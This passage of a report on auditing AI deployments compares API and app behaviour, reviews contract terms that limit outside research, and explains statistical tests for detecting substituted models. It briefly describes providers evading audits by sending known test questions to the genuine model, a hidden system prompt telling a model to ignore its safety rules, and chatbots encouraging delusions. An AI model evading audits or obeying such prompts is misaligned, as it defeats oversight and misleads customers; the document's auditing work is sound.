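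GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app. The app version also suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did somewhat worse than the API. OpenAI offers the two API models specifically so that people can evaluate what ChatGPT users get, so they are about the best stand-ins for the app that researchers could have.

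A researcher with only the API would have correctly concluded that GPT-5 handled these conversations better than GPT-4o. But they would have overestimated the improvement, because GPT-5's API version was the best of the four and GPT-4o's was the worst. They would also have missed how much help GPT-4o's app users were getting.

The results also changed within two months. Kirgis and colleagues based their method on the SpiralBench benchmark, which had run the same 14 openings in August 2025, and compared its results with their own API results from October. In August, GPT-5 produced about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the good outweighed the bad by a similar factor, although the API model had the same name. Differences in method between the two projects might explain some of this, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same over the same period, so a real change in GPT-5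 is the more likely explanation.

The exact ratios are not very reliable, because there were 14 conversations per version and the human graders agreed only moderately. The finding that the versions differed in opposite directions for the two models is harder to dismiss, because it held whether people or GPT-5 did the grading.

Smaller comparisons also found gaps in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim, with higher scores meaning more endorsement. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same on both, at 74.8 and 71.7. In another round of tests, its API score stayed at 75 while the web version mostly scored zero. A finding that two versions match may therefore hold only for the month of the test. *Is your LLM an Agressive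 Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models through both the API and the chat products, and found less hostility in the API answers. One might expect the opposite if the chat products had stricter safety rules.

### Refusals and sources

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared moderation in the API and web versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In October 2025 they sent both versions of each model 100 sensitive questions and statements on subjects such as religion, politics and crime. They concluded that the web versions consistently moderate more, meaning that they refuse, water down or hedge their answers more often.

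The evidence that ChatGPT's web answers are more moderated than its API answers depends heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers in pairs and found the web answer more moderated in 78 cases and the API answer in five. GPT-4o judged the same pairs and found the web answer more moderated in 18 and the API answer in 13. The two human raters, who worked together and were co-authors of the paper, found the web answer more moderated in three cases and the API answer in one. A separate program, which labelled each answer individually, found more moderation in Gemini's API answers (89%) than in its web answers (78%).

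The prompts also differed slightly. The researchers began every request by telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. They put this in the system prompt on the API but had to put it in the user's message on the web, and models can treat the two differently. The direction of the result may well be right, since all three judges leaned the same way, but the human ratings give little reason to think the effect is large.

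Answer length, which can be measured without a judge, differed clearly between the web and API versions. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's API answers were 34% longer than its web answers. An office that uses an assistant for summaries would notice such a difference, even if nobody could say which version was more cautious.

Different versions of a model may also rely on different material when they search the web before answering. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for shopping advice, using 117 questions that real people had typed to chatbots. They sent each question to the consumer app without logging in, then to the API a fraction of a second after the app had answered. They repeated the exercise three times.

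Of the websites displayed in either the app's or the API's answer, 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini appeared in both. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs, the two answers had no websites in common.

Much of this disagreement between app and API is ordinary variation, because two answers from the same app also differ. When the team repeated a question in the ChatGPT app, the two answers shared only 26.0% of their websites, and in the Gemini app they shared 29.8%. The rest of the disagreement follows a pattern. ChatGPT's API favoured manufacturers' own sites, while its app showed more reviews from technology publishers. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its app to show YouTube. An auditor who used the APIs to check whether the apps' shopping advice was independent would have misjudged both, and would have thought ChatGPT relied more on manufacturers than it did.

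Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not be sure that they had tested the same model through the ChatGPT app and the API. The app did not display its model's name, so they asked it which model it was using and chose the API model named in the answer. Such answers are unreliable. The study therefore shows that the app and the API gave different results, but it does not rule out a difference between the models as a cause.

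### Enterprise and consumer accounts

These studies don't show whether the enterprise version of an assistant behaves like the consumer version of the same brand, which is what a council or hospital would most like to know. Wang and colleagues used one type of account for each developer, and the other teams compared APIs with products for the general public.

The Stanford team tested ChatGPT with Enterprise accounts but used paid consumer subscriptions for Claude and Gemini. The 4.6-point gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking is therefore between the API and a new Enterprise workspace. It does not measure how that workspace compares with the free app.

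Two studies offer indirect evidence of a difference between the consumer and Enterprise versions. Klem and Peters, and separately Wang and colleagues, gave ChatGPT 5.3 quarrels told from both sides. In one study, the model sided with both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in the consumer app than through the API. In the other, it did so 3 points less often on Enterprise accounts than through the API, which could be chance. The consumer version may have been more prone to agree with users than the Enterprise one. But one study used 1,000 pairs of stories and the other 100, the teams may have worded the task differently, and the model may have changed between the studies. Someone with both kinds of account could test this by sending the same stories through each on the same day.

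The evidence shows that a result from one version may not describe another. It doesn't show that results usually fail to carry over, and many of the gaps were only a point or two. It also gives researchers no correction to apply, such as subtracting three points from an API score. The size and direction of the gap depended on the model, the task and the date, so nobody could have predicted DeepSeek's result from Claude's.

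The same problem would affect the university's test of the benefits letters. Suppose the consumer app suggested a fraud check for 12% of letters with a foreign-sounding name and 10% of the others. That two-point gap is no larger than the differences found in these studies when researchers changed only the route, so it might well be absent from the council's assistant. A gap of 30 points would be much harder to dismiss, and the council would have good reason to run the letters through its own assistant.

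### What a stand-in can show

Researchers sometimes test a stand-in even when they could test the product. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), a study of housing advice, gives two reasons for doing so. If a chatbot fails to mention a cheap flat, an outsider can't tell whether the model left it out or the search software never found it. The listings also change daily, so nobody can repeat the test. Lo therefore gave three models a fixed list of 120 real New York listings for each of 150 imaginary renters, and asked for recommendations through the API.

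This made it possible to work out what the models had missed. In 39.0% of cases, another flat on the same list was cheaper than the recommended one, with a shorter commute and at least as many bedrooms. The study cost $57 in API fees. Testing chat products is much slower. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and developers' terms may forbid automated testing of these products.

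Lo also tested whether the advice changed when the renter's details, such as their name, hinted at a particular identity. Of 48 comparisons planned in advance, 47 showed no reliable difference, and the other slightly favoured renters with housing vouchers. Lo says this result applies only to choosing from a fixed list. Earlier studies found that models steered people by race when allowed to suggest neighbourhoods freely. A property website could use one of the models Lo tested and still discriminate if its search software left some flats off the list before passing it to the model.

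A clean result from a stand-in is weak evidence about a product, since any of the product's other layers could introduce a fault. A bad result carries over somewhat better. A bias that appears with no system prompt, search or stored memory probably comes from the model's weights, so anyone who uses the same weights has reason to look for it. For the benefits office, a bad result from the API would be a good reason to test the assistant, but it would not prove that any claimant had lost money.

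A stand-in is most informative when the tester can say what it has in common with the deployed system. If the tester reports the snapshot, the test date, and that they used the API with no system prompt, a council can at least ask its supplier whether the deployed system uses the same snapshot. The name "ChatGPT" alone doesn't help the council much.

### Case notes in social care

Whether test results carry over from one version to another can matter a great deal in social care. Councils in England keep long records on older people who need help at home, and some social workers now use AI models to summarise these records. If a summary understates someone's needs, that person may get less care.

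Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested four models on records of 617 older people from a London local authority. He made a second version of each record, changing only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith", who could not get around her flat unaided, became "Mr Smith" with the same difficulty. The models summarised both versions at several lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were recent releases at the time, and the other two were older models included for comparison.

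Llama 3's summaries of men's and women's records did not differ significantly in tone, themes or choice of words, but Gemma's did. Gemma's summaries of men's records were more negative in tone, focused more on physical and mental health, and described men's conditions more directly. A more negative summary may help a man, because councils allocate care according to need. A woman with the same difficulties could seem to be coping better than she was.

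These results would give a council reason to worry if its software used Gemma, and some reassurance if it used Llama 3. A council that didn't know which model its software used could conclude very little from them.

Even a council that knew it was using Llama 3 could not be sure that the reassuring result applied to its own system. Rickman used the version with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, and a supplier might use a larger or newer one with its own instructions. Real files can cover decades, but he left out records longer than 500 words because they exceeded the card's memory. He also left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific medical history, because swapping the gender would have changed their meaning, though these may be among the cases where bias matters most.

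Rickman also used Llama 3 to prepare the test, having it tidy the original notes and write the gender-swapped versions, then checked that each pair matched sentence by sentence in length. Llama 3 may treat text in its own style more evenly than a social worker's rough notes. Gemma and the older models received the same tidied text, so this could have favoured Llama 3 in the comparison. Repeating the test with versions swapped by hand would show whether it did.

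The method carries over better than the results. Rickman published his code, and any summarising tool can be tested by giving it two records that differ only in gender and comparing the summaries. A council could test the tool its staff use without knowing the underlying model or the system prompt. It would need permission to use real records, or it could write fictional ones.

A test of this sort can't show whether a social worker later corrects a summary, ignores it or copies it straight into the file. Finding that out requires talking to the people doing the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities for a study published in February 2026.

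Interviews have an advantage over all the experiments in this section because the people interviewed use the deployed system, with their employer's settings and real case notes. They can tell researchers things that testing an API doesn't reveal, such as mistakes no tester had thought to look for and whether they have time to read a draft properly before signing it off. They may also mention tools that their managers don't know about.

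But a social worker could use Gemma for a year without noticing the pattern that Rickman found. She would see a summary of Mrs Smith's needs, which might be accurate in every sentence, but she would never see the one for an otherwise identical Mr Smith, and the difference only becomes visible across hundreds of pairs. Interviews also can't establish how often something happens. The 39 people interviewed came from 17 authorities, an average of just over two from each, which is too few to judge any one council's tool.

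A council could combine the two approaches fairly cheaply. It could run pairs of records through its own tool, then give the summaries to social workers who didn't know about the swap. Each social worker would see only one version and recommend a number of hours of care. If Mr Smith got more hours than Mrs Smith, the council would know that the difference in wording had affected the recommendations.

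## What keeps outside researchers out

A council can test its own AI tool, but outside researchers may be unable to run the same test because the developer's contract forbids it, they cannot get an account, or the work would take too much time and money. A developer can lift a contractual ban by changing its terms, but that would not give researchers access to a classified network.

### What the contracts forbid

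Comparing an API with a chat product can require sending the chat product thousands of questions, but several developers' consumer terms forbid automating this. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) say users may not "programmatically extract data or Output", though separate terms apply to people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly agreed. In April 2026, xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* for its chatbot, Grok, also prohibited "using bots to access" the service.

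Researchers can avoid the ban on automated queries by pasting in every message by hand, as the research assistants did in the study of delusional conversations. That is feasible for a few dozen conversations but not for the tens of thousands of responses that Klem and Peters collected. Business terms, which also cover the API, allow automated queries because APIs are built for them. This gives researchers another reason to test the API instead of the app.

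The table adds three sets of business terms: OpenAI's Services Agreement, published in May 2025; Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*; and xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprises, a May 2026 version that the company has since replaced.

| Terms | Automated queries | Reverse engineering | Building a competitor | Publishing test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Banned | Banned | Banned for models developed with its outputs | No ban in the terms themselves |
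| OpenAI, business | Allowed through the API | Banned | Banned for models developed with its outputs, with exceptions | No specific ban, but public statements about the relationship need permission |
| Anthropic, consumer | Banned without an API key or permission | Banned | Banned | No specific ban, but users must not expose the company to "reputational harms" |
| Anthropic, business | Allowed through the API | Banned | Banned | No ban in the terms themselves |
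| xAI, business, May 2026 | Allowed through the API | Banned | Banned | The terms ban benchmarking itself |

The bans on reverse engineering may cover more than copying software. OpenAI's business terms define reverse engineering to include any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of the service. A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, or works out which model a product uses, could arguably breach those terms. The ban does not apply where it would conflict with the law, but most researchers would need a lawyer to know when that is.

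AI companies' terms can also restrict safety research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching its safeguards. The paper concludes that the terms would bar research into how easily users can bypass those safeguards, even when the aim is to expose weaknesses so they can be fixed.

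Other clauses can restrict research, seemingly by accident. OpenAI required its approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic's ban on inferring people's emotions could stop a psychologist from using Claude to study loneliness. Google's rules were spread across the Gemini API terms, its general API terms and a separate policy on prohibited uses, so it was hard to tell which applied. Davidson and colleagues analysed the wording and did not interview researchers, so their study can't show how many projects the terms have stopped.

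The contracts differ most on publication. Cognition sells AI coding tools to companies, and under its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". If a bank found security flaws in one in ten of the programs these tools wrote, it could fix them but would risk breaching its contract by publishing the figure. Similar clauses are common enough in database software to have a nickname, the DeWitt clause. In *DeWitt Clause*, a thread on a Google forum, a customer reads Google Cloud's terms as requiring written consent before anyone publishes benchmarks of its Spanner database.

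xAI's May 2026 terms went further and barred business customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". Read literally, this would stop a customer from running an automated accuracy test on a product it was paying for, even if it kept the results to itself. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now sells Grok, and the restrictions section of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, no longer contains this ban. It refers customers to a separate acceptable use policy, which they would have to check before testing anything.

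Under OpenAI's standard agreement, neither side may make "any public statement about its relationship" with the other without written permission. A council that signed it unchanged would apparently need OpenAI's consent before announcing that it used ChatGPT, unless the law required disclosure. The Google terms supplied through Carahsoft, an American reseller of software to public bodies, are less restrictive. Customers may say publicly that they use Google, and Google accepts that public-records laws may apply to them.

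These are standard terms, and many organisations negotiate their own. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) surveyed the terms of 86 products, mainly to see how they handled copyright and legal disputes. It left out four enterprise products, including IBM Watson, because their suppliers typically rely heavily on private documents. A researcher who wants to know whether a hospital's contract forbids publishing test results may therefore have to ask the hospital. Most of the terms surveyed let the provider change them at any time, so a test allowed in January might be forbidden by June.

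The restrictions still apply when a customer buys through an intermediary. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* applies Anthropic's bans on reverse engineering and building competing products to the copy of Claude that Amazon hosts. Carahsoft's contract files for government buyers contain the same restrictions from OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceXSI requires its customers to impose terms on their own users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. If the benefits assistant ran on Grok, the software company that built it could not give the university more freedom than the company itself had.

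### Can developers enforce these rules?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would enforce many of these restrictions. At the time, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke the terms. The paper's main argument is that a licence gives permission to use something the licensor controls, but model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing.

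A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. However, federal copyright law can override state-law claims that would create rights similar to copyright, and Henderson and Lemley think recent court decisions may have made this more likely. They expect American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to give developers limited help. They also think the bans on building competitors are probably weaker in court than the bans on harmful uses.

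Even a researcher who would win in court can lose access, because a developer can close an account without going to court. Anthropic may suspend a business customer when it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules. xAI's May 2026 terms let the company close an account at any time, at its sole discretion. A ban partway through a study could ruin it.

The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to deter researchers. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research finding that terms can still deter people after the law has made them void. In their survey, the terms of 75 of the 86 products required users to cover certain losses or legal claims against the provider, and in 64 of those, breaking the terms could trigger this duty. A cautious university lawyer might advise against a project even if the developer would probably never challenge it.

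Organisations have more to lose than a lone researcher. OpenAI's business agreement normally excludes claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but not when the customer has broken the restrictions on use. OpenAI can also suspend the service. If a council gave an account to a researcher who broke the rules, its caseworkers could lose their AI assistant, although the agreement lets OpenAI ask the council to suspend only the researcher's account. Irish law governs the agreement for business customers in the UK, so an analysis of American copyright and contract law may be of little use to an English council. A ban on publishing results may also be easier to enforce than the other clauses, since it doesn't obviously depend on anyone owning a copyright.

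### Systems that outsiders cannot open

Only people the customer admits can use an enterprise workspace, but the customer is often free to admit a researcher. Under OpenAI's business terms, users can include consultants, students and "any other person authorized by Customer". If the benefits office used ChatGPT Enterprise directly, it could give the university team accounts, provided each person had their own and the council took responsibility for how the accounts were used. SpaceXSI allows contractors and consultants to use its services, but "solely on Customer's behalf". That would cover a researcher hired by the council, but might exclude one who insisted on choosing the questions and publishing the answers.

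A council would have a better reason to hesitate over giving researchers access if the assistant could search its case files. With an ordinary caseworker's account, a researcher could read about claimants' illnesses, debts and family troubles. The claimants gave the council this information to get help with their rent, and many would object to a stranger reading it. The council might also break data protection law by allowing it. A hospital would have the same problem with patients' notes.

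Sometimes the records researchers need no longer exist. SpaceXSI offers business customers an API option that deletes prompts and replies within an hour, and warns in its terms that this may limit audits that need historical data. The company could not recover the material even under a court order. If a council used this option for an assistant that helps with claims, deletion would protect claimants' privacy. But unless the council kept its own copies, nobody could later establish what the assistant had suggested about a particular person, even with permission to investigate.

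A reseller that wants to help may not have the information researchers need. It might know the name of the model it rents but not how the developer trained it or which snapshot produced a particular past answer. If its supplier won't disclose these details, the reseller can only pass on a brand name. Researchers could still test the finished product but would struggle to tell which other products the results applied to.

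On classified networks, researchers also need a security clearance and a reason for access. Someone who has both could test a system such as Claude Gov, but might not get permission to publish the results or even describe the test. University researchers usually publish their methods so that others can check them. Here, colleagues without clearance could not repeat the test, and readers would have to trust the agency and the tester.

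### Releases to approved customers

For part of June 2026, most researchers could not use some of the newest American models, even if they paid. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 June that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 approved customers, so researchers could not ask one to run a test. The company called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become the long-term default. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

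Anthropic had earlier taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, within days of their launch, to comply with a government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, was still unavailable that day, and it is unclear exactly when the limits on either model ended. Anthropic had always reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners, so most researchers would not have had access to it anyway.

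A delay of 13 days does little harm to a study that takes six months. Such delays could do more harm if the government made these reviews routine, because approved customers might start relying on a model before any independent researcher had tried it. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a voluntary process in which officials can examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were deciding who got access company by company, without a law or process to govern their decisions. She described no way for researchers to apply.

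### Money and time

Testing through an API can be very cheap, as it was in Lo's housing study. An enterprise product can cost far more, because the supplier may sell it by the year or set a minimum purchase. Under OpenAI's agreement, customers generally can't cancel a minimum commitment, and if the contract ends early they usually owe the unpaid remainder immediately. SpaceXSI's standard subscription lasts a year, is paid in advance and is usually non-refundable. A team that needs access for two weeks might therefore have to pay for a full year.

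Testing a chat product is also slow. At Wang and colleagues' pace, one account needs 30 hours to get through 1,500 questions once, and they repeated each question five times. Pasting questions in by hand avoids breaking the ban on automation but uses up research assistants' time, which is probably the largest cost for a small university team.

By the time outside researchers publish their results, the developer may have changed the product. Wang and colleagues finished testing GPT-5.4 in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 was on general release by July. A model can also change while its name stays the same, as GPT-5 apparently did. OpenAI's agreement requires it to warn business customers about updates that materially reduce what the service can do, but this may not cover an update that makes an assistant slightly more suspicious of claimants.

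Studies of contracts go out of date in the same way. Newman and Sawicki collected contract terms between January and May 2025 and published in August 2026. Old findings can still be useful, since an organisation may keep using an older model and a newer one may have the same fault. But a supplier can reply that it has fixed the problem, and a researcher who has lost access can't check.

### Reasons for secrecy

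Suppliers and their customers have four main reasons to keep researchers out: privacy, trade secrets, the risk that rivals will copy a model, and the risk that attackers will learn how to defeat its safeguards. All four concerns are real, but they justify different restrictions, and few justify refusing every kind of test.

Privacy is a good reason to keep the university out of the benefits office's live system, but not to refuse it a test copy with the same model, system prompt, filters and guidance documents but only fictional claimants. The university could then run its letters through the copy without seeing anyone's file. The test could miss some faults, since fictional letters may be tidier than real ones and the copy would have no stored memory. If the university found a difference between the two sets of letters, council staff or an auditor bound by confidentiality could look for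 the same pattern in real cases.

Suppliers can justify withholding weights, training data and perhaps system prompts as trade secrets because these cost money to develop. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to stop outsiders from asking the product questions, because the answers reveal little that the customer's own employees can't already see. Suppliers also already share some confidential information with customers. Once a year, a business customer can ask OpenAI for independent auditors' reports on its security controls, which the customer must keep confidential. A similar arrangement could cover tests of accuracy or bias, though a council's claimants would learn nothing from it unless the contract let the council publish a summary.

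A ban on publishing performance results is particularly hard to defend as protection for trade secrets. If a bank reports that a coding tool made mistakes in 10% of tasks, the supplier's rivals don't learn how the tool works. Suppliers could argue more convincingly that careless benchmarks mislead buyers, given how widely the judges disagreed when Lipphardt and colleagues compared moderation in two versions of ChatGPT. A contract could reduce that risk by requiring customers to publish their method and give the supplier time to respond.

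The fear of copying is also reasonable. A rival can send a model many prompts and train a cheaper model on the replies, a technique called distillation, and a researcher's queries may look much the same in the developer's logs. This justifies limits on volume, identity checks for heavy users and a ban on training rival models with the replies, but it does not require a ban on testing. A few thousand summaries of fictional benefits letters would be of little use to anyone building a competitor to ChatGPT. OpenAI's own contract already draws a finer distinction by letting customers use outputs to develop models that sort or classify data, provided that they don't distribute or sell those models.

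Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. This would help with consumer apps and APIs, where the researcher already has an account and mainly needs permission. It would help less with the benefits assistant, because the university would still need the council to grant access.

The argument about attackers is strongest when a researcher finds a way round a safeguard. If the researcher publishes a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. It makes sense to require researchers to report such flaws privately first and to leave the most dangerous details out of the published paper. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers will have fewer tools against misuse if courts refuse to enforce their terms, but they would rather have legislators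 than companies decide which uses to prohibit. These concerns don't apply to the university's letters, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that an assistant is biased against foreign names.

A short list of approved users is easier to justify when a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, because access itself may be dangerous. Even so, outsiders need some way to check whether the danger is real. According to AsiaOne, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable 5 offline. He may have been wrong, but other experts could not test the model to find out while it was unavailable. The government could have added a few independent evaluators to its list of approved users and let them publish their conclusions without the technical details.

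## Testing whether two versions are the same model

Anyone who can send questions to two versions of a model can test whether they behave alike, even without seeing the weights. The tester asks both versions the same questions many times and compares the answers. Repetition is necessary because a model normally generates text partly at random, so even a single version will answer the same question differently.

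### Comparing two sets of answers

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same probability of giving any particular answer. The tester collects a sample of answers from each version, measures how far apart the samples are, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. Testers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 or 0.01.

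Measuring the gap between two piles of text is difficult, because two long answers almost never match word for word. A common solution is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a similarity score, k, for any two answers. The score might be the number of positions at which both answers have the same character. The formula is:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from version A, y and y′ are two answers from version B, and E is the average over many such pairs. The tester adds the average similarity among A's answers to the average similarity among B's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between A's answers and B's. If the versions are the same, A's answers resemble B's as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero.

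To get a p-value, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the MMD again. Any gap between the new groups is due to chance, because they no longer correspond to the versions. The tester does this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that produced a gap at least as large as the one between the two versions.

### A worked example

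Suppose a tester prompts each of two versions 100 times for a number from 1 to 10. Version A returns 7 in 80 responses and version B in 60. The tester only needs to compare how often each version returns 7, so a simple test of two proportions is enough.

Across both versions, 140 of the 200 answers (70%) were 7. If both versions answer 7 at that rate, the gap between two samples of 100 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.065. The observed gap of 0.20 is about 3.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Shuffling the version labels gives a similar p-value, about 0.003.

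The MMD leads to the same conclusion. The similarity score here is 1 if both answers are 7 or neither is, and 0 otherwise. Two answers from A match 68% of the time, two from B match 52% of the time, and an answer from A matches one from B 56% of the time. The MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, about ten times the average for shuffled groups.

The tester now has good evidence that the versions behave differently on this question, but doesn't know why. Version B could be a new model, or the same model with a different randomness setting or a new system prompt, perhaps one that discourages predictable answers. The numbers would look the same in each case.

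A test that finds no difference also doesn't prove that two versions are the same model. If the tester had asked each version only 20 times and got 16 sevens from one and 12 from the other, the percentages would be the same as before, but the p-value would be about 0.17. Two versions might respond similarly to a question about numbers but differently to benefits letters, so a council should test its assistant with the kind of text it handles.

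### Which Llama is this?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied the MMD to language models sold through APIs. It used Meta's Llama models because Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the originals and use their answers as P. In simulations using continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages, with an average of ten continuations per passage, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and money.

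In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers' software. The endpoints belonged to nine companies selling access to four Llama models, and 11 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, as did some of Amazon's, while Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed every test. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.

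Some of the gaps were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. But a version that differs from the original is not always worse, and on a programming test the MMD was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. The results are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of what these companies serve now.

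Customers and outside researchers can't run the original weights of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, but they can compare a version's answers with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested resellers of closed models this way and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from the official versions' on sets of maths and science questions. The paper warns that a dishonest reseller could still pass the test, because the test covers only the questions sampled.

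### Substitutes that are hard to catch

A provider that wanted to save money unnoticed could substitute a model that behaves very much like the original. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated such a provider and tested several checks in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The table shows how the checks performed, mostly against quantised copies.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a program to recognise each model's writing style | About 50% accuracy in telling a quantised copy from the original, no better than guessing |
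| Ask the model what it is | Models usually gave their family name but seldom their size or precision, and a system prompt could make them give a false name |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its quantised copy 77.8% |
| Turn off randomness and look for identical answers | Answers from API services never fully matched those from a local copy, across 100 questions |
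| Compare samples with the MMD | Detection fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of answers came from the quantised copy |

The writing-style check is much better at telling apart completely different models, for which earlier research reported about 98% accuracy. Requiring identical answers is too strict, because small differences in hardware and software can change a reply even when the weights are the same.

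The MMD test detected fewer than 20% of substitutions in smaller models, even when every answer came from the quantised copy. This is far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, so a customer shouldn't assume the test will work equally well on every model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues showed that such tricks could work, but not that any provider uses them.

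Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder for a provider to detect. It sends the API 100 ordinary questions from real conversations, each only once. The tester collects 100 answers to each question from a genuine copy of the model. The genuine copy then scores every answer, including the API's, by how highly it would have ranked each word as the next one. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere when the answers to a question are sorted by score. Its positions across the 100 questions should therefore be spread evenly, and bunching suggests a different model.

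The researchers varied the share of answers that came from a substitute, from none to all, and averaged the detection rates. For a heavily quantised (4-bit) copy of Google's Gemma, the new test averaged 39% and the MMD 21%. For Llama the two were nearly equal, at 64% and 63%. Both averaged below 10% for more lightly quantised (8-bit) copies of Gemma and Mistral, another open model, so neither could detect those reliably. A customer may not mind a substitute this close to the original, but it might still differ on rare or sensitive questions that the test did not include.

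The rank-based test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with averages of 86% to 90%. An auditor would want to know about such a prompt, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a failed test doesn't prove that the provider has swapped the model. Formatting can mislead testers too. The MMD flagged one provider's copy of Mistral in every trial because the provider left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to about 21%.

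The rank-based test also requires the tester to run a genuine copy of the model, so customers and outside researchers can't use it on closed models.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

The random-number question in the worked example resembles a method Bruckner (2026) used in *One Token Is Enough*. Bruckner asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals and other one-word answers, using ten kinds of question in four languages, and usually repeated each of the 40 combinations 30 times. The study collected 326,047 responses for $34.44.

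Different models can favour different answers to the same question. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of two different models.

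To turn these distances into a test, Bruckner chose a cut-off at which the test rejected genuine models as often as it accepted impostors. With all 40 combinations, each kind of error occurred 7.3% of the time. Eight combinations, or about 120 questions, gave an error rate of 10.6%, and a single combination gave 23.3%.

A 7.3% error rate may still be too high to justify accusing a supplier. Suppose 1,000 organisations test their suppliers, and 50 of them are receiving the wrong model. The test would flag about 46 of those 50, but also about 69 of the 950 receiving the right one. Most of the flagged organisations would therefore be receiving the right model, so an organisation that gets this result should repeat the test with more questions before confronting its supplier.

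The error rate may also be too low, because both halves of each model's answers came from the same period and mix of providers. Bruckner found that the test was less accurate when the reference answers came from a different provider. Of 34 comparisons between two providers of the same model, ten exceeded the cut-off for unusual differences. About 95% of pairs of different models also exceeded it, so the paper overstates the result when it says the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do.

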